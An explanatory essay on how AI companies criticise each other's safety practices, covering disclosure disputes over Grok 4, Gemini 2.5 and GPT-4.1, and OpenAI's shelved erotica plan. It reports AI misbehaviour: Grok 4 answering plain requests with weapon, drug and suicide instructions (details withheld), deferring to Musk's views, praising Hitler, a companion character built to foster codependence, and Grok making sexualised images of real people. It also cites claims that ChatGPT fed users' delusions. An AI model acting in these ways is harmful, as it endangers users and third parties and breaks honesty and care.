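# When AI Companies Criticise Each Other's Safety: How Far to Believe Them, and What Could Replace It

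## What rival criticism is and how AI companies report on safety

Rival criticism is a public statement by an AI developer, its leaders or its staff that a competitor's safety or ethics falls short. The practice is about as old as the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, were both founded partly in objection to another company. The critics usually know the technology well, but they gain if customers, recruits or regulators believe them. Some have later done something close to what they criticised.

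The term "rival criticism" excludes ordinary commercial disputes. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees that OpenAI considered Anthropic's financial figures inflated, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That dispute is about how to account for sales made through partners and has no bearing on whether either company's models are safe.

### The companies

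A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Seven companies come up repeatedly in these disputes.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk among its founders. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, according to DW (2026). Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It calls itself an "AI safety and research company" (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. It grew out of DeepMind, a London firm that Demis Hassabis and others founded in 2010 and that Google bought in 2014.

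Musk launched xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for its Llama models, which outsiders can download and run. Microsoft is a long-standing investor in OpenAI and a partner of the company, and also builds its own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became widely known in January 2025, when it released a cheap and capable model that anyone could download.

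These companies compete, but they also do business with each other. Anthropic sells its models partly through Google's cloud service, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. So a company may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a rival as well as to attack one.

### How developers report on safety

A good deal of rival criticism is about paperwork, so it helps to know what the papers are.

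Before releasing a model, a developer normally runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Testers might ask the model for help with the steps of making a biological weapon, have it try to break into a practice computer network, or check whether it deceives the person instructing it. They also try to write prompts that get around its safeguards. The developer then publishes a system card (some companies say "model card") with the model, describing the tests, the risks identified and the safeguards in place. The company writes the card itself, chooses the tests and decides how much detail to include.

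A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the policy before it knows what its next model will be able to do. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the core of a good framework is a set of if-then rules. If a model shows a measurable sign of danger, such as a score above a certain level on a test of weapons knowledge, the company must meet a measurable standard of protection, for instance against theft of the model or misuse by customers. If the company can't meet the standard, the framework should commit it to pausing development or release until it can.

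Actual frameworks are looser than that. Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and that of Cohere, a smaller developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 per cent. Some caution is needed in reading these results because one of the paper's authors helped devise the benchmark, AI risk management is a young field, and the scores measure what a document promises, which may differ from what the company does.

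According to the paper, most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as a pause, so an outsider who accuses a company of breaking its own policy will often struggle to prove it. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, so a rival's lapse can become a reason for a company to lower its own standards. Stelling and colleagues note that this could let standards slide across the whole industry.

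Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first safety frameworks in 2023, when no law required it. Most other large developers followed after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised to publish frameworks. Companies also published cards and ran pre-release evaluations out of custom or because they had promised to. The European Union's legal duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must evaluate a model that poses "systemic risk", and can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework.

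California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. A company that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Accusing an American company of non-disclosure in 2026 may therefore mean accusing it of breaking the law, whereas in the first half of 2025 the same accusation meant the company had broken a custom or a promise.

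### What rivals criticise, and who does the criticising

The simplest complaint is that a company has not disclosed safety information. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a system card. This kind of complaint is also the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the document.

Other criticism is about a product's design. In early 2026, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertising campaign that mocked advertisements inside a chatbot. The campaign was clearly aimed at OpenAI, which had decided to include them, though it didn't name the company, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima reprinted.

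Rivals also criticise each other's release decisions, above all the decision to let anyone download a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of the dangers of such open models. The heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have all criticised him directly or indirectly, some for exaggerating those dangers and others for being gloomy about AI in general or holding too much power. This account comes from *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), Z Finance's Chinese translation of a report by The Information, which also points out that open models compete with Anthropic's closed ones.

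Charges about internal conduct are much harder for outsiders to check. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and later founded a competing lab. She testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best-known criticism of a rival's governance, meaning who controls a company and for whose benefit. Musk testified that by late 2022 he feared Altman was trying to "steal the charity" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). OpenAI answered that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever and that the suit was meant to help Musk's company xAI. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims,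 according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

The speaker also matters, because a chief executive's words carry the company's authority even when they are unprepared. When Altman announced a deal in early 2026 for OpenAI to do classified work for the US Defense Department, which was then in open conflict with Anthropic, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a post on Anthropic's internal Slack. A message to staff becomes public only if somebody leaks it to a reporter, so it is a borderline case under the definition. It may be a better guide to what the speaker believes than a press release, although the head of a company that size has to expect leaks.

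Company statements go through lawyers and press officers, but they can be just as sharp. In a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) told Musk "You can't sue your way to AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) OpenAI argued that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit OpenAI in 2017 and had registered a company for the purpose. It was answering a charge about its governance by accusing Musk of hypocrisy, and that accusation needs checking as much as the original charge did.

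Individual employees have less to gain from a sale and less authority to speak for anyone else. The researchers who complained about Grok 4 wrote under their own names. An advertisement, by contrast, is meant to win customers. According to To Vima's reprint of the Journal article, the Super Bowl campaign fitted a brand strategy that people inside Anthropic describe as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

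### Two companies founded in answer to a rival

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it therefore seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of correspondence made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman did not name any lapse by Google in the email, and seems to have been bothered by who would own the result.

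Musk was more specific, saying in an interview that he used to be close to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, but came to think that Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a victory for it would be very bad news. He had proposed calling the new organisation Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind.

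Within two years, Musk's co-founders were making the same complaint about him. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders were negotiating over a for-profit arm. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Two of the co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk has since testified that his majority would have shrunk as new shareholders came in, but OpenAI says he gave no assurance of that. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018.

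The worry about Google may well have been sincere, but it was also convenient for people who wanted to build the technology themselves, and readers can't separate the two from the emails alone. One commenter on the archive suspects that Musk would have found some other fault in the competition if Page had been more careful, which is plausible but impossible to test.

Anthropic's origin is similar, and the accounts of it conflict. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT, and left at the end of 2020. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* oversimplifies the split as a matter of principle, with Amodei believing a company could build AI both fast and safely and Altman putting speed and market dominance first. The Journal investigation in To Vima confirms that Anthropic's founders left over safety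 concerns, but it also describes years of fighting over power and credit. Amodei was angry, for example, that Brockman and Altman had left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. His terms for staying were that he report directly to the board and not have to work with Brockman.

He also had an argument about principle. In a memo from his last weeks, he distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. Within five years, Anthropic was competing with OpenAI to list on the stock market first.

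The two companies still disagree about what happened. According to the Journal, Brockman proposed in 2017 to sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and Amodei thought this close to treason. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's summary in Chinese, reports that OpenAI told The Atlantic it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), citing the same Atlantic article, reports that when the two sides negotiated the departure, they discussed whether each could speak ill of the other in public. By 2026 both were doing so.

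The split may also have sped up the industry. Reuters, citing four unnamed people, reported that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, that Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, and that ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI might have released a chatbot soon anyway, but if the sources are right, a company founded partly out of worry about OpenAI's approach to safety gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models.

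This history raises three questions about the current disputes. The first is why companies criticise a rival and then do the same thing. Some may never have meant the criticism, while others may have given in to pressures that affect every developer. The second is whether the criticism improves the industry's norms. The third is whether outside evaluators, who have no competing model to sell, could take over as critics.

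## Checking whether the accusation is true

A post about a competitor often contains several claims, and some may be true while others are false or impossible to settle. A reader can first separate the claims, then ask what evidence would show each one to be false and whether anyone outside the company could get it.

### What an outsider can check

Claims that a document is missing are the easiest to check, since one link to the document refutes them. Claims about a model's behaviour are the next easiest, because anyone with a subscription can type in the same request. But a model may answer the same request differently on different tries, and the company can change the model's instructions or filters overnight, so a test means little without a date and a description of what the tester asked.

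Checking a claim about internal practice, such as whether a company ran a particular test before release, depends on records that the company holds. Outsiders see such evidence only occasionally, through a leak or a court case, as with Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo. Motive is even harder to establish, and even private emails like those between OpenAI's founders may not be enough.

The claims that are easiest to check are often the least important. Whether a file is on a website matters less than whether the company tested its model properly and acted on the results. A critic who can prove that the file is missing will be tempted to make the separate claim that the company didn't do the testing either.

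### The Grok 4 criticism of July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Around the same time an earlier version of the chatbot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised. Boaz Barak of OpenAI then wrote a thread on X, Musk's social network, calling xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #125*, reprinted it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless".

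Barak is a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, and Marks does similar work at Anthropic, according to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. So both had relevant expertise and both worked for a competitor. Barak said so in his first sentence. "Reckless" and "irresponsible" are judgements, and they are only as good as the factual claims underneath them:

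| Claim | Critic | Kind of claim | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI released Grok 4 without a system card | Barak, Marks | Missing document | A published card |
| Grok 4 gives advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods | Barak | Model behaviour | Consistent refusals of plain requests |
| Grok 4 looks up Musk's views before answering political questions | Marks | Model behaviour | Search records without such lookups |
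| The companion characters try to amplify emotional dependence | Barak | Design and effect | Design instructions or user data pointing the other way |
| xAI does nothing to assess safety before release | Marks, on one reading | Internal practice | Dated test records |
| The other leading labs publish model cards | Barak, Marks | Documents at several companies | A leading lab that released a model without one |
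| The criticism is not about competition | Barak | Motive | Nothing an outsider could obtain |

Grok 4's lack of a card was easy to confirm. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer with no competing model to sell, also noticed that it had none. Nolan asked xAI whether a card existed or would be published, and got no reply (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

To check Barak's claim about dangerous advice, someone had to try the model. A pseudonymous user, Eleventhsavi0r, did so on 10 and 11 July and posted the results on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). The tester avoided jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Most of the requests were plain, some with the words "for educational purposes" attached. Grok 4 gave instructions for making nerve agents and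 fentanyl, helped with growing plague bacteria, outlined how to build a nuclear weapon, wrote extremist propaganda and described a method of suicide. In several cases, the summary of its reasoning labelled the request as dangerous or illegal, but the model still gave instructions.

That covers all three of the topics Barak named, so his claim holds up fairly well. But this is one person's report, and the tester rightly cut out the dangerous details, so readers can't judge whether the instructions would have worked. The tester admitted that the nuclear answer was not very usable. The post also gives no count of refusals and no results for the same requests on other companies' models. Barak had said that even DeepSeek's R1, which is easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes requires a jailbreak, but confirming that comparison would require a side-by-side test. The tester did not try malicious code,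 child safety or advanced biological weapons.

The model also changed while people were arguing about it. By 15 July xAI had added some basic keyword filters, though the tester wrote that they blocked none of the methods in the post. Anyone repeating the tests in August might have got different answers even if the July report was right.

Commenters mostly argued about what the results meant. One said that refusing ugly requests has almost nothing to do with the risk of a future AI disempowering humanity, so xAI could hardly be negligent for skipping it. Another replied that the failure still showed carelessness compared with other labs. Someone later pointed out that xAI itself says it relies on safeguards to prevent biological and chemical misuse. This point seems the strongest, because if the safeguards don't work, xAI has failed at something it says it is doing, whatever one thinks about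 extinction risk.

Marks's claim about Musk's opinions was the best supported, because xAI admitted it. The company explained that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the model's standing instructions and published the change. Willison linked to the new line, which requires answers to come from "independent analysis".

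The companion characters are a more mixed case. Barak wrote that they take the worst existing problems with emotional dependence on chatbots and try to amplify them. *Grok 4 Various Things* reproduces what users reported to be the hidden instructions for one character, Ani. They tell the model to act as a girlfriend in a "codependent" relationship, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. If the text is genuine, it is good evidence about the design, and about as close as an outsider gets to seeing what a company intended. It doesn't show what the character does to the people who use it. For that someone would have to study users over time, and Barak offered no such study. (OpenAI's own later plans for adult content raise the question of whether his employer did something similar, but they couldn't make him wrong about Ani.)

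The critics had less evidence for their claims about internal testing. Marks wrote that Google and OpenAI "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", and that xAI does not. He may have meant only that xAI had not both tested its model and documented the findings, which was true, since it had documented nothing. Many readers will have taken him to mean that xAI had not tested at all, which he had no way of knowing.

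Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders couldn't check his denial either, and as an adviser he had a stake in the dispute. Marks had a stronger case when he asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, doesn't resolve the dispute, because it gives results for the versions then available to customers but not the dates of the tests.

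Barak was more careful here, writing only that it was "unclear" whether xAI had done any safety training. The LessWrong tests can't settle this, because a model can behave badly whether its company didn't try to make it safe or tried and failed. Eleventhsavi0r wrote in the comments that, as they understood it, xAI did have filters meant to catch such requests, but they worked poorly. Sarah Constantin made a related point about the MechaHitler episode in a post that thezvi quotes. The company may have been careless, or perhaps nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will never do such a thing. Both could be true, but only carelessness is a criticism of xAI in particular.

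### Was publishing really the norm?

The attack drew much of its force from comparing xAI with other labs. Barak wrote that every other frontier lab, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, at least publishes a model card with some evaluations. Marks said xAI had broken with "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". Outsiders can check these claims, and the record from the spring of 2025 is more mixed than either suggests.

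Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in late March 2025 without a model card, while advertising it as ahead of competitors on common benchmarks. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release.

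Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". It lacked, for instance, detailed results from attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers. He thought the delay might mean that Google hadn't finished its safety tests before release. It might also mean that Google had finished them but now held back results until a model left preview (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Nobody outside Google could tell which was true. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

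A longer report seems to have followed in late June, but in August sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They also objected that Google would not confirm whether government testers had examined the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. The lawmakers had also asked Google to define "deployment" as the moment the public can use a model, so that it could not delay the documentation by calling a release a "preview".

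OpenAI's lapse was different. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". It did publish a report for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which did better on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model. Tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would hold back a release. Kahn and Nolan point out that outsiders had no way to know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. Earlier in the year OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the card for it. Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's first one.

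Barak's sentence is true if it means that each of those companies eventually published something about its leading models, but not if it means that they published a card for every model or published on the day of release. Marks's version is more accurate because he acknowledged that Google and OpenAI "have issues", although "best practices followed by other major AI labs" is still generous to the other labs.

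The companies had also promised different things. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies agreed at the White House to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the current state of the art. xAI did not sign that agreement, but it did sign the commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. These called for openness about capabilities and risk assessments but, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, allowed exceptions for sensitive commercial information. Google may therefore have broken a more specific promise by publishing its report late than xAI did by publishing none. A critic can fairly accuse xAI of breaking a custom, but would need to show that the exceptions did not cover its silence about Grok 4 before accusing it of breaking a promise.

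While a model card is missing, it is hard to see a difference between a company that will publish it late and one that never will. People are already using the model, and outsiders know nothing about its risks beyond what the company tells reporters. Google said in April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Hendrycks said in July that xAI had tested Grok 4, but outsiders could not check either statement when it was made.

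The timing is also awkward for the critics. When Nolan reported on the Grok 4 dispute on 17 July, the model had been out for eight days, which is less time than Google had taken to publish its first card. But xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without published safety tests, and it wouldn't say whether a card was coming. Both facts counted against it. Publishing a card late is on balance a lesser fault than not publishing one, because people can check and criticise a late card, as Bankston did with Google's. It is still a serious fault, because a warning would be most useful in the weeks after a launch.

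GPT-4.1 looks closer to xAI's case than Google's delay does, since OpenAI never intended to publish. OpenAI's defence has some merit, because if it had tested a stronger model and found the risks tolerable, the risks of a weaker one are probably tolerable too. But models with similar abilities can behave quite differently depending on how a company trains them, and OpenAI alone decided what counted as "frontier". The omission was less serious than leaving a flagship model undocumented, but Barak's employer made it three months before he wrote that every other lab publishes. None of this excuses xAI, which had released its most capable model without publishing any safety results.

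### A claim that nobody could check

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said that Anthropic's governance had never been tested. A single real test would refute this claim, but there is no agreed meaning of "tested" here.

The problem showed up the same month, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes an administration reaching for "ever more drastic levers of state power" over the industry, and over Anthropic in particular. Someone defending Anthropic could call that a severe test, but someone on Achiam's side could answer that obeying a government order reveals little about a company's governance,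 since the company had no real choice.

Anthropic's conflict with the Defense Department earlier in 2026 is a better candidate because it put government business at risk, but it doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic could have stopped the management from giving in if it had wanted to. That would take a case in which the people running the company disagreed with the people meant to guard its mission, and outsiders could see who won. OpenAI had a very public case of roughly this kind in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. If Anthropic has had a quieter one, the evidence is in board minutes that Achiam had presumably not seen.

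Achiam could have made a narrower claim, for example that Anthropic's board has never blocked a release that management wanted. Outsiders couldn't check that today either, but everyone would know what evidence would settle it, and Anthropic could publish that evidence or explain why it won't. Achiam may well be right that nobody should rely on safeguards that have never been tested under pressure. But his actual remark only raises a question for Anthropic to answer, and isn't a reason to think worse of it than of any other company whose board meets in private.

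## Checking whether the critic did the same thing

Some critics later do what they criticised, and readers are often too quick to call this hypocrisy. For example, a company attacks a rival's product and announces something similar a few months later, and people compare the two headlines without checking how similar the products are.

### Five questions

A critic commits the same fault when its own conduct matches what it criticised in act, seriousness and circumstances. Five questions help to establish this:

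1. Was the act the same?
2. Was it as serious?
3. Did it come before the criticism or after it?
4. Did the company ship it, or only announce it?
5. Did the critic explain the change?

The first question causes most of the trouble, because any two acts can count as the same if they are described vaguely enough. "Putting users at risk" applies to every company that has released a chatbot. The fairest description is usually the critic's own. A company that criticised a rival for publishing no safety report has done the same thing if it also published none, but not if it published a thin one.

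Seriousness depends on how many people the act affected, how badly it could hurt them and whether the company could undo it. Timing matters because critics who are already doing what they condemn should know it, which is decent evidence that they are insincere. If they start doing it a year later, they may have learned something or given in to pressure, and the original criticism could have been sincere.

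An announcement shows what a company is willing to do, but a product that nobody can use yet hasn't hurt anybody. When a company explains its new policy, a general defence is less convincing than an explanation that addresses its earlier criticism and names something that has changed since, such as new evidence or a new safeguard.

### Altman, the "sexbot avatar" and erotica

In August 2025 Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram on her podcast that OpenAI could do many things that would "juice growth or revenue" but be badly out of line with its long-term goal. He said he was proud of how rarely the company got distracted (The Singju Post, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next*, 2025). When Abram asked for an example, he answered, "Well, we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet" (quoted in O'Brien, *Dating chatbot expert*, 2025).

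Altman named no competitor, so this was at most implied criticism of a rival. But xAI had released Ani, the flirtatious companion character that Barak attacked, only weeks before, and many listeners probably guessed that Altman meant xAI.

In October he announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, once OpenAI had more age checks in place. heise online's *Adult Mode* gives the wording and notes that it was unclear whether "erotica" meant a little flirting or something more explicit.

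An avatar is an animated character, whereas erotica can be plain text. OpenAI had also relaxed its rules on sexual writing by February 2025, when its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts, according to Fortune (2025). So Altman can hardly have meant on the August podcast that OpenAI rejected all sexual content, and it is wrong to accuse him of reversing that position.

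The October plan went beyond text, though. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the December version would also act like a friend and be very "human-like" for users who wanted that. A human-like friend that writes erotica has much in common with Ani, even without the animation. Zilan Qian, who studies dating chatbots at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, told O'Brien that erotic content would bring OpenAI "quick money". If she was right, erotic content was the kind of temptation that Altman had been proud of resisting.

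It is harder to say whether OpenAI's plan was as serious a problem as xAI's product. The instructions that users attributed to Ani called for jealousy and codependence, and OpenAI announced nothing like that. But some of OpenAI's advisers feared a similar result. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes warnings about unhealthy emotional attachment and one adviser's fear of a "sexy suicide coach". Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages was wrong about one time in ten, a high error rate for a system meant to keep children out.

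OpenAI never shipped the feature. It moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, then put the plan on hold indefinitely in late March. The company confirmed this to the Financial Times, according to Android Authority, and said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats before deciding. Some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for so little gain. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* adds that investors became alarmed after xAI's Grok produced child sexual abuse material. A competitor's failure may therefore have restrained OpenAI more than its own principles did.

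*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a 6 September article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. The feature appears not to have launched by early December.

Altman defended the October plan by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing the policy to age limits on R-rated films. This is a reasonable argument for letting adults read what they like, but it doesn't explain why a temptation in August had become a matter of principle by October. Better age checks might have been a good explanation, since they would have removed one of the main objections, but OpenAI's own tests suggest it was too confident in them.

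So Altman went against the spirit of his August remark, but OpenAI did not do what xAI had done. His employer's product announcement does not make Barak a hypocrite either. The Next Web reports that some employees questioned the plan, but it is unknown whether Barak was one of them.

### Altman on Mythos

Altman then made the opposite criticism, accusing a rival of being too careful, or at least of making a show of it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, but did not release it to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), about 40 organisations got access, including the twelve members of Project Glasswing, a partnership for sharing security information.

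Altman responded on Core Memory's episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, published on 21 April 2026. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he said some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that". He compared Anthropic to someone who announces "We have built a bomb" and then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to customers of its choosing. He also said some of the safety concerns were legitimate.

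On 14 April, a week before the podcast came out, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, as it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). On 30 April TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was also restricting access to a later cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the limited preview began on 7 May. Because the first restriction came before the podcast, this isn't quite a case of a man mocking a precaution and then copying it.

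The earlier restriction makes Altman look worse in one respect, because he can't say that he changed his mind after the podcast. It also suggests that he may never have objected to vetting users. His remark could mean that it is wrong to restrict a dangerous model, in which case OpenAI was already doing what he criticised. Or it could mean that it is wrong to frighten people about a model and then hand-pick who gets the protection. The second reading seems fairer, because he conceded some of the safety concerns.

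On that reading, the two companies' conduct differed considerably. Anthropic withheld Mythos from everyone outside its chosen group. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, with safeguards, and held back only a version that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a known software flaw to illustrate the levels of access. For ordinary users, GPT-5.5 declines to write code that exploits the flaw, but it will write the code for vetted defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run the code against a live test server. OpenAI wrote that it meant the Cyber version to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

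OpenAI limited access for the same reason, that a model trained to refuse less needs tighter control over who uses it. The company expected to widen access as its checks on identity and use improved. In April it had promised to rely on "clear, objective criteria" and to admit thousands of individual defenders to its wider programme. These are real differences from a list of 40 organisations.

The differences between the two companies' policies are smaller than they first look, however. The preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber went only to defenders of critical infrastructure, and OpenAI decided who qualified. By June the two policies were converging. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described OpenAI as using a "similar two-tier system", while Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 200 companies and governments and was working on a formal access programme.

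OpenAI's own announcements were also somewhat alarming. In April it wrote that cyber risk was "already here and accelerating" and that future models would rapidly surpass the best specialised models of the day. This is milder than the bomb in Altman's parody, but his joke about the shelter could be made about any company that sells defences against a danger its own models increase.

Anthropic's warnings had some substance too. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that simulated a 32-step attack on a company. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. No model before Mythos had completed it. The result supports the claim that the danger was new, though it can't show whether 40 organisations was the right number. It also makes OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 harder to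 judge, because OpenAI either had safeguards good enough to make wide access safe or took a risk that Anthropic had declined to take.

OpenAI had itself held back a model and announced the reason. In 2019, when Dario Amodei still worked there, it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse.

A third restriction, in June, should not count against Altman. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners at launch because the US government asked it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI objected to such a process as a "long-term default", which is consistent with what Altman had said in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions in July.

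Altman was criticising caution, so people worried about safety should mostly be pleased if OpenAI became more careful than his rhetoric. Calling him a hypocrite for that could give executives a reason not to adopt precautions they once mocked. Altman still owed listeners an explanation of how OpenAI's vetting differed from Anthropic's, and OpenAI's posts give only part of one.

### Musk's warning about ChatGPT

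In January 2026 Musk wrote on X, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT" (Firstpost, 21 January 2026). He was responding to a post about alleged links between ChatGPT and several deaths. Asianet Newsable reported that the post came from an influencer who mostly covers cryptocurrency. Shortly before, according to Complex, Musk had commented on a report of a murder-suicide, calling it "diabolical" and writing that AI must "not pander to delusions".

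Altman replied that ChatGPT faced contradictory complaints and that OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users. He then brought up Grok's sexualised images and deaths linked to Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot.

That winter, people had used Grok to "nudify" photographs of real people, including children, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Axios reports that users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent after xAI issued a safety fix. The controversy was already public when Musk posted his warning.

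But it was a different act from the one he was criticising. The complaint against ChatGPT is that long conversations fed users' delusions or helped them towards suicide. The complaint against Grok is that it gave users a tool for abusing other people, who may never have used it themselves. The safeguards also differ, so a developer might detect a user in crisis and still fail to stop image abuse, or the reverse.

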